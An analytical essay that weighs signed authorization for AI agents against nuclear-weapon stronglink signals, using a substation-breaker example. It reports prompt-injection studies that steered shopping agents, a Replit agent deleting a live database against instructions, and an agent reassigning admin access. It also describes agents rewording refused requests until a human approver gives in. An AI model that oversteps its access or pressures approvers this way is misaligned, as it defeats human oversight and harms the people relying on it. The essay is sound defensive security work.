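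Cryptographers usually assume that an opponent knows the signature method and the public key, and can obtain signatures on any messages it chooses. A scheme is secure if no opponent with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of then producing a valid signature on a message the signer never signed. An agent that knows everything about breaker 7 except the private key therefore gets almost no help from its knowledge or speed in forging a signature.

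The definition counts only new messages as forgeries. If the agent gives a false reason for opening breaker 7 and the operator signs, the signature is still genuine. The agent may also find a key left in a file it can read, and then it doesn't need to forge a signature. This explains the rule against giving credentials to the model and a similar rule in AP2, which requires a company that signs mandates for its users to make sure that its agent can't reach the signing key or use it without the Trusted Surface.

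Retries are a danger mainly at the point where a person decides. A billion guesses a second do not threaten a 128-bit tag, but an agent can also repeat a refused request in different words, with a new reason or to the operator on the next shift. Suppose, for illustration, that operators wrongly approve one bad request in a hundred, independently each time. After 100 bad requests, the chance of at least one approval is

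1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Even a single bad request would have a one-in-a-hundred chance of being approved, ten times the one-in-a-thousand limit for a weapon's safety subsystem. Real decisions are not independent, because an operator may become suspicious, or tired and careless, after several similar requests.

A single-try stronglink prevents retries by locking after the first wrong event. A verifier could similarly block all further requests from an agent after a refusal until a person had reviewed the case. This would have a similar drawback, because an operator who mistakenly refused a justified request would lock the agent out while the transformer continued to overheat.

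## Whether signed authorization matches a unique signal or moves the trust

Both a unique signal and a digital signature let designers ignore most of the equipment on the path between a person and a dangerous device. They differ more at the ends of that path. A critic could object that signing only moves the trust from the AI agent to the keys, verifiers, displays and signers there.

The table assumes a sound signature method and an operator who signs each request with a hardware key, as in the breaker example.

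| Property | Unique signal | Signed authorization | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental production | Events are easy to produce, their order is not | Noise can't produce a signature, but a fault can release one or skip the check | Better against noise only |
| Knowledge held along the path | One event at a time | A public key, then the whole approval in one message | Equal until the operator signs |
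| Independence of steps | 24 separate choices | One verdict | Worse |
| Damaged comparator | A wrong event jams the mechanism | The result is a stored value | Worse, unless designers add protection |
| Number of tries | One, in modern stronglinks | Guessing is hopeless, but an agent can repeat requests | Better against guessing, worse against persuasion |
| Custody of the source | The pattern stays on a separate key | The private key never leaves its device | Better, if a person holds the device |
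| Deliberate misuse | Outside its purpose | Prevents forgery but not deceit | Better, but incomplete |

The probability that stray pulses will imitate a unique signal is also the probability that they will open the stronglink, unless the stronglink is damaged, because the signal's events move the parts that open it. The probability that an invalid signature will pass the check is far smaller, but it doesn't include faults that operate the breaker without the check.

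Before the operator signs, nothing in the substation can produce an approval, just as an empty unique signal reader cannot produce the signal. After the operator signs, one message contains the entire approval, and any device that stores the message can deliver it. In a proper unique signal channel, no device holds the entire signal. This difference matters less than it seems, because Sandia's designers also stop relying on a stronglink once someone has entered its signal.

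Signing falls furthest short of a unique signal in the independence of its steps. A signature may have 512 bits, but sending them in 512 separate messages wouldn't help, because the verifier would collect them and produce a single pass-or-fail result. Damage can change that result directly, as the stuck flag did in Cooper's example of 429 software tests. Two signatures would come closer to the weapon's arrangement if separate verifiers checked them and each verifier controlled its own switch.

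Repeated guessing is no threat to a signature, but nothing in its mathematics limits how often an agent can ask a person to sign.

The read-only key for a unique signal reveals its whole pattern every time someone uses it, so designers have to worry about stray copies. A hardware key reveals only a signature for one statement. This improves custody, provided that a person holds the device, which AP2 does not always require. According to *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), either the user's own credential or a key held by a trusted agent provider may sign a mandate. In the second case, the signature proves what the provider did, and the merchant has to trust the provider's claim that the user approved.

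Mueller and colleagues did not intend the unique signal to stop a determined adversary, so its failure to do so isn't a defect.

### An agent with a valid credential

Mueller and colleagues write that "a weapon system can be no safer than its least safe element." We can look for the substation's least safe element by following the approval for breaker 7 from the agent to the moment the breaker opens.

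The agent may already hold a working credential. In July 2025, an AI coding agent from Replit deleted a live database for an application that the software investor Jason Lemkin was building. By Lemkin's public account, he had told it to make no changes. The agent used the access it already had, with nothing stolen or forged, and the database could not distinguish an approved deletion from any other. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. Requiring a signature for deletions would have helped only if the agent could not sign them itself.

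Hardy describes an older form of this problem in *The Confused Deputy*. Tymshare, which rented out computer time, had a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. It could also write debugging output to any file a user named. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The compiler had permission to change that file although the user did not, and it had no way to specify whether it was acting on the user's authority or its own.

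Tymshare first added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. The rules for opening a file had already grown to fourteen logical operators. Hardy's remedy is a capability, a single object that identifies a file and authorizes its use. If users pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, they can't make it write to a file they have no right to change.

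An agent with a standing credential for breakers 5 to 8 is in the compiler's position when it reads a maintenance email. The email's writer may influence which breaker the agent chooses, and the credential supplies the authority. The operator's signed statement works more like a capability because it both names breaker 7 and authorizes opening it. It helps less if the agent holds signed statements for two breakers and must choose between them. Hardy also warns that systems which added capabilities to older permission rules sometimes ended up with the disadvantages of both. Requiring signed statements adds very little protection if the breaker also still accepts an old maintenance password.

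An agent can also be wrong about whom it serves. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week test of AI agents. In one case, an agent with valid credentials mistook an outsider for its owner, deleted its own memory and configuration files, and reassigned administrative access.

### A verifier that somebody had to build

Reading the source code of the program that the verifier at breaker 7 runs is not enough to establish that the program is safe. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, explains why. He altered a compiler so that it added a hidden entrance whenever it translated the login program, and added both alterations whenever it translated a new copy of itself. He could then remove every trace from the source code, and the hidden entrance would still appear in each new version. He argues that no amount of checking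 source code protects people from tools they have no reason to trust, and that such faults are even harder to find in hardware.

This conclusion is a little too bleak, because programmers can now rebuild a suspect compiler with an unrelated one and compare the results. This exposes the alteration unless both compilers share it. The check depends on independence, just as the use of two stronglinks does. It also takes extra work that few buyers of a circuit breaker would do.

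The attack on SolarWinds, an American maker of network management software, shows the same weakness in code signing. Intruders tampered with the build process for the company's Orion product, so SolarWinds signed and distributed updates that contained the intruders' code. After the discovery in December 2020, the company estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an affected version. A customer who checked the signature would have found it valid. It proved that the update came from SolarWinds and that nobody had changed it since signing, but the intruders had added their code before then.

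If the substation's verifier installs any update with its manufacturer's signature, its safety depends on the manufacturer's build system as well as on its own code. A steel discriminator also depends on its factory, but nobody can change the teeth of thousands of installed stronglinks with a software update.

### What the signer sees and understands

In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit through a transaction that Bybit's own signers had approved. According to the exchange's chief executive, Ben Zhou, all the signers saw the correct address in the interface, but the message they signed changed the program that controlled the wallet. The signatures were valid, and the required number of people had signed.

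Several signers are supposed to offer the same kind of protection as two stronglinks in series. Suppose that each of three signers wrongly approves one bad transaction in a hundred. If their mistakes are independent, all three approve it one time in a million. Now suppose that they share an interface, and that it disguises one bad transaction in a thousand so well that everyone approves it. The chance becomes

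1/1,000 + 999/1,000 × 1/1,000,000 ≈ 1/1,000,

which is a thousand times higher. A fourth or fifth signer at the same interface would make almost no difference.

A hardware key does not necessarily solve this problem. Under WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys, the device holding the key signs a number that can stand for the request, but the device doesn't display the request. As Kodathala and colleagues point out, users see only what the web page shows them.

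Even when the display is truthful, authorization still depends on the operator's understanding of the situation. Suppose the screen correctly shows "open breaker 7", but the agent has misread the temperature of a cool transformer. The operator signs, the verifier accepts the statement, and the breaker cuts off a healthy transformer, even though every part of the authorization system has worked correctly.

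People can also misjudge when to enter a unique signal. But the signal has a single meaning, which its users learn in advance, so no screen has to explain what a sequence of As and Bs will do. A signed statement can authorize anything its fields can express. That flexibility makes it useful for AI agents, but it also makes safety depend on what the screen shows and whether the reader understands it.

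### Signed purchases under prompt injection

Debi, Zhu and Sen Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, tested whether valid signatures in AP2 protect a decision. They built a shopping agent with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. In ten normal trials, it never put an irrelevant product first. After the researchers added hidden instructions to a merchant's product description, that merchant's product came first in all ten trials, though the mandates remained valid. In six of those trials, the ranking clearly contradicted the user's request. The study used one task, one model and ten trials per condition, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

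Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran a larger set of tests on AP2's own sample software. On the default model, text from a merchant caused the agent to look up another customer's payment details in 90 per cent of 50 trials. In another 50 trials, the agent assembled a purchase that differed from the displayed listing 56 per cent of the time. The researchers reached these rates by rewording the text over several rounds. The first versions succeeded in 32 and 14 per cent of trials, so the higher rates apply to an attacker who keeps revising the text.

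The third test matters most for signatures. The merchant's text made a factual claim about the products and contained no instructions. On the default model's successor, the agent recommended the more expensive item in 73 per cent of 90 trials. The researchers scored the recommendation, not a completed payment. A purchase based on such a recommendation names a real product at its displayed price, so a verifier would find no inconsistency.

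Louck and colleagues propose additional checks that compare a signed purchase with the listing, the payee and the total. These checks rejected all seven kinds of altered purchase the researchers tested, without false alarms. But they accepted all 68 purchases in which a factual claim had steered the agent to the more expensive product.

The factual claim's success rate varied widely by model. It was between 23 and 73 per cent on seventeen Google models, 41 per cent on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and 1.2 per cent on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Training can apparently reduce the problem, but neither price nor general capability predicted which models would resist. A merchant or bank that receives a valid mandate therefore can't infer from the model's price or capability that the agent chose well.

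AP2's designers could reply that they promised only that the signed limits would bound the damage, not that agents would make good decisions. The results are compatible with that claim, but they show that the protection depends heavily on someone filling in the limits. The sample agent for purchases with the user present left them empty. When the researchers applied the kinds of limit used by the other sample agent, a list of permitted payees rejected all 634 redirected payments. A price ceiling rejected all 534 inflated totals but accepted all 597 purchases with an unwanted extra item, because the total hadn't changed.

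Louck and colleagues would address steered choices that pass every check by asking the user to confirm any product that costs more than the cheapest suitable one. This rule flagged all 68 steered purchases, but it also flagged all 16 legitimate requests for a more expensive product in which the user had stated no budget. If one in a hundred flagged purchases resulted from manipulation, 99 of every 100 prompts would be unnecessary. A stated budget removes the unnecessary prompts, but the user then has to know in advance what a reasonable price is.

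### When moving the trust is a gain

The strongest defense of signing is that Sandia's unique signal also moves the trust, from the whole weapon system to a separate key and a stronglink, so the complaint that a scheme "only moves the trust" would apply to both.

Moving the trust is a gain if it goes from a large, unpredictable system to a small, separate, testable part. A language model may respond differently to two versions of the same request, and nobody can examine all the text it might read. A verifier can be a short program that always treats the same input the same way. Engineers can test each of its rules and may be able to prove some of its properties.

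By this standard, a hardware key and a simple verifier are good places to put trust, and a display is a reasonable place if it shows only a few kinds of request. The operator's understanding is a poor place, because no laboratory can demonstrate that a person will misjudge fewer than one request in a thousand under all conditions. Signing therefore helps to the extent that it relies on the key and the verifier, and helps much less when everything depends on a tired person reading a screen.

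Kodathala and colleagues give a precise test for whether an approval is independent of an agent. They define the agent's reach as everything it controls, including its memory, its tools, the channels it can write to, the computer it runs on and any credentials stored there. The approval is independent if an attacker with realistic computing power who controls all of that has only a negligible chance of getting an unapproved action carried out. A passkey on the agent's own computer fails this test, although it would count as a separate factor when a person logs in.

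The paper acknowledges that independence is necessary but not sufficient, because a person can still approve a harmful action that the screen describes truthfully. *Mandato* (2026) also separates control from the agent. It proposes to enforce signed mandates in the communication protocol and keep a linked record of what happened, but its evaluation is still only planned.

**Approval for each action.** *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a signed message with two flags. One means the agent is acting within its mandate, and the other means a person approved this specific action. The second flag must come with the approver's own signature over the action's details. A breaker could therefore require only the first flag for a temperature reading, but the second before opening.

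Someone still has to decide in advance which actions need fresh approval, and an action that is harmless alone may become dangerous in combination with others. The software that runs the agent also supplies the identity of the service the agent is contacting, so that software must be trusted too.

Approving each action doesn't control what runs if the action can change afterwards. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten software systems for running agents. They were able to measure whether an action could change between approval and execution in eight of the systems, and it could in four. None of the ten produced a record of approval that an outside party could verify.

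**Trusted displays.** The same researchers built a gateway outside the agent's reach. The gateway turns the request into a standard description, displays it and sends it to the user's phone to be signed. It then carries out only the stored request. To test the display, they used 15 language models as approvers, as some companies already do. When the agent wrote the description, the models caught 30 per cent of the attacks. When the gateway wrote it, they caught 98 per cent, but refused 16 per cent of harmless requests designed to resemble attacks. Most of these refusals resulted from a flaw in the test material.

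No people took part, so the results don't show how a human operator would perform. They suggest that the source of the text matters a great deal, even when the approver stays the same. The separate phone had no measurable benefit over a trusted display on the agent's own computer, though it could help if an attacker took over that computer.

Kodathala and colleagues also used Tamarin, a program for proving properties of security protocols, to show that their gateway ties each approval to one action and uses it only once. The proofs rest on three stated assumptions, including that the display accurately shows the action being approved. When they removed an assumption, the corresponding attacks reappeared. An engineer still has to trust these assumptions, but they are spelled out exactly, which is not true of most approval systems.

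None of the seven agent systems in which the researchers could measure flood protection limited approval requests within a single run. The researchers' own gateway limits requests, merges duplicates and locks out an agent after repeated refusals, but flooding still succeeded between 45 and 60 per cent of the time against a simulated human approver. That result depends on how the researchers modelled fatigue, but it doesn't support the idea that a rate limit can replace a real lockout.

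Blocking the agent after one refusal would do limited harm at the substation, provided that the operator could still act without the agent. Substations normally have protective relays that open a breaker automatically when a measurement passes a fixed limit. If the overheating transformer had such a relay, it would still be protected while a mistaken refusal delayed the agent's request. But a relay protects only against the faults it was designed to detect.

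### The black channel

Engineers who connect emergency stops and other safety equipment in factories face a problem much like Sandia's. They want to use ordinary networks without proving that every switch and cable is safe. So they treat the network as a "black channel", which means the safety analysis doesn't rely on its inner workings. All the safety measures are in the devices at the two ends.

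The sender adds a sequence number, an identifier and a checksum to each message, and the receiver expects a valid message within a fixed time. If a message is missing, late, repeated, damaged or from the wrong sender, the receiver puts the machine into a safe state, usually by stopping it. IEC 61784-3, the international standard for these networks, generally allows communication errors to account for only 1 per cent of a safety function's permitted failure rate. If the whole function is allowed to fail dangerously once in ten million hours, communication errors may cause at most one such failure in a billion hours. Sandia's designers likewise reserved almost all of a safety subsystem's allowance for failure for the hardware.

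A unique signal's events must not carry sequence numbers, because the channel could use them to repair a wrong order. In a black channel, by contrast, the receiver uses sequence numbers to reject messages that arrive out of order. The black channel method is safe only if the receiver keeps working, so engineers have to build and test the receiver to a high standard.

A checksum detects accidental errors, but a person or an agent who knows the method can compute a valid one for a false message. The European railway standard EN 50159 therefore calls for cryptographic protection on networks that outsiders might be able to enter. A signed statement for breaker 7 could travel over a black channel in the same way. The nonce would prevent repetition, the expiry time would limit delay, and the signature would reveal damage or a false sender.

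Railway signalling also has a remedy for the stuck flag. In many systems, two computers process the same information, and a comparator allows a green light only while they agree. The comparator's output has to keep changing, and if damage fixes it at either value, a relay releases and the signal turns red. A verifier with this kind of output would not open breaker 7 merely because a flag was stuck at "correct".

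This arrangement still depends on the circuit after the comparator. A damaged circuit can oscillate, and Sandia's designers considered a regular alternation one of the easiest patterns to produce by accident. Railway engineers can accept this risk if the circuit is short, enclosed and well understood, so that they can analyze its failures one by one. The unique signal was meant for cables too long and varied for such analysis. The last stretch of wire at breaker 7 is probably more like the railway circuit, but it would need the same careful design.

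The greater difficulty is that a breaker has no obvious safe state, whereas a train signal can turn red and a damaged weapon can stay inert. Leaving breaker 7 closed may let the transformer burn, but opening it may cut power to a hospital. Someone must decide which outcome to prefer before anyone can build a fail-safe comparator, and the answer may change from hour to hour.

### Conditions for a closer equivalent

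For actions with a clear safe state, a signed authorization could come much closer to a unique signal if its designers met these conditions:

- The agent cannot read, write to or run anything that holds the private key or controls the approver's display.
- Each approval covers one fully specified action, and trusted software produces the display from the same data that the key signs.
- The verifier is small enough to test thoroughly, and an update needs an independent rebuild as well as the publisher's signature.
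- A refusal blocks further requests until a person has reviewed the case.
- Neither a steady voltage nor a single stored value can operate the final switch.
- The approver has information about the situation that didn't come from the agent.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. A second thermometer on the transformer is easy to add, but getting an independent opinion on whether an agent has chosen the right supplier, or the right change to a large program, may take as long as doing the work without the agent.

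A designer could also use both methods, much as American weapons have a permissive action link for security and stronglinks for safety. The breaker's circuit would contain two switches in series. One would require a valid signature, and the other would be a mechanical discriminator that required a unique signal from a separate key, sent one event at a time along its own path. An electrical fault that damaged the verifier would still have to produce the unique signal to close the second switch.

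The second switch would offer no protection against an agent that had learned the pattern and could reach the switch's input line. Only the signature and the operator's judgment could then prevent the agent from operating the breaker.
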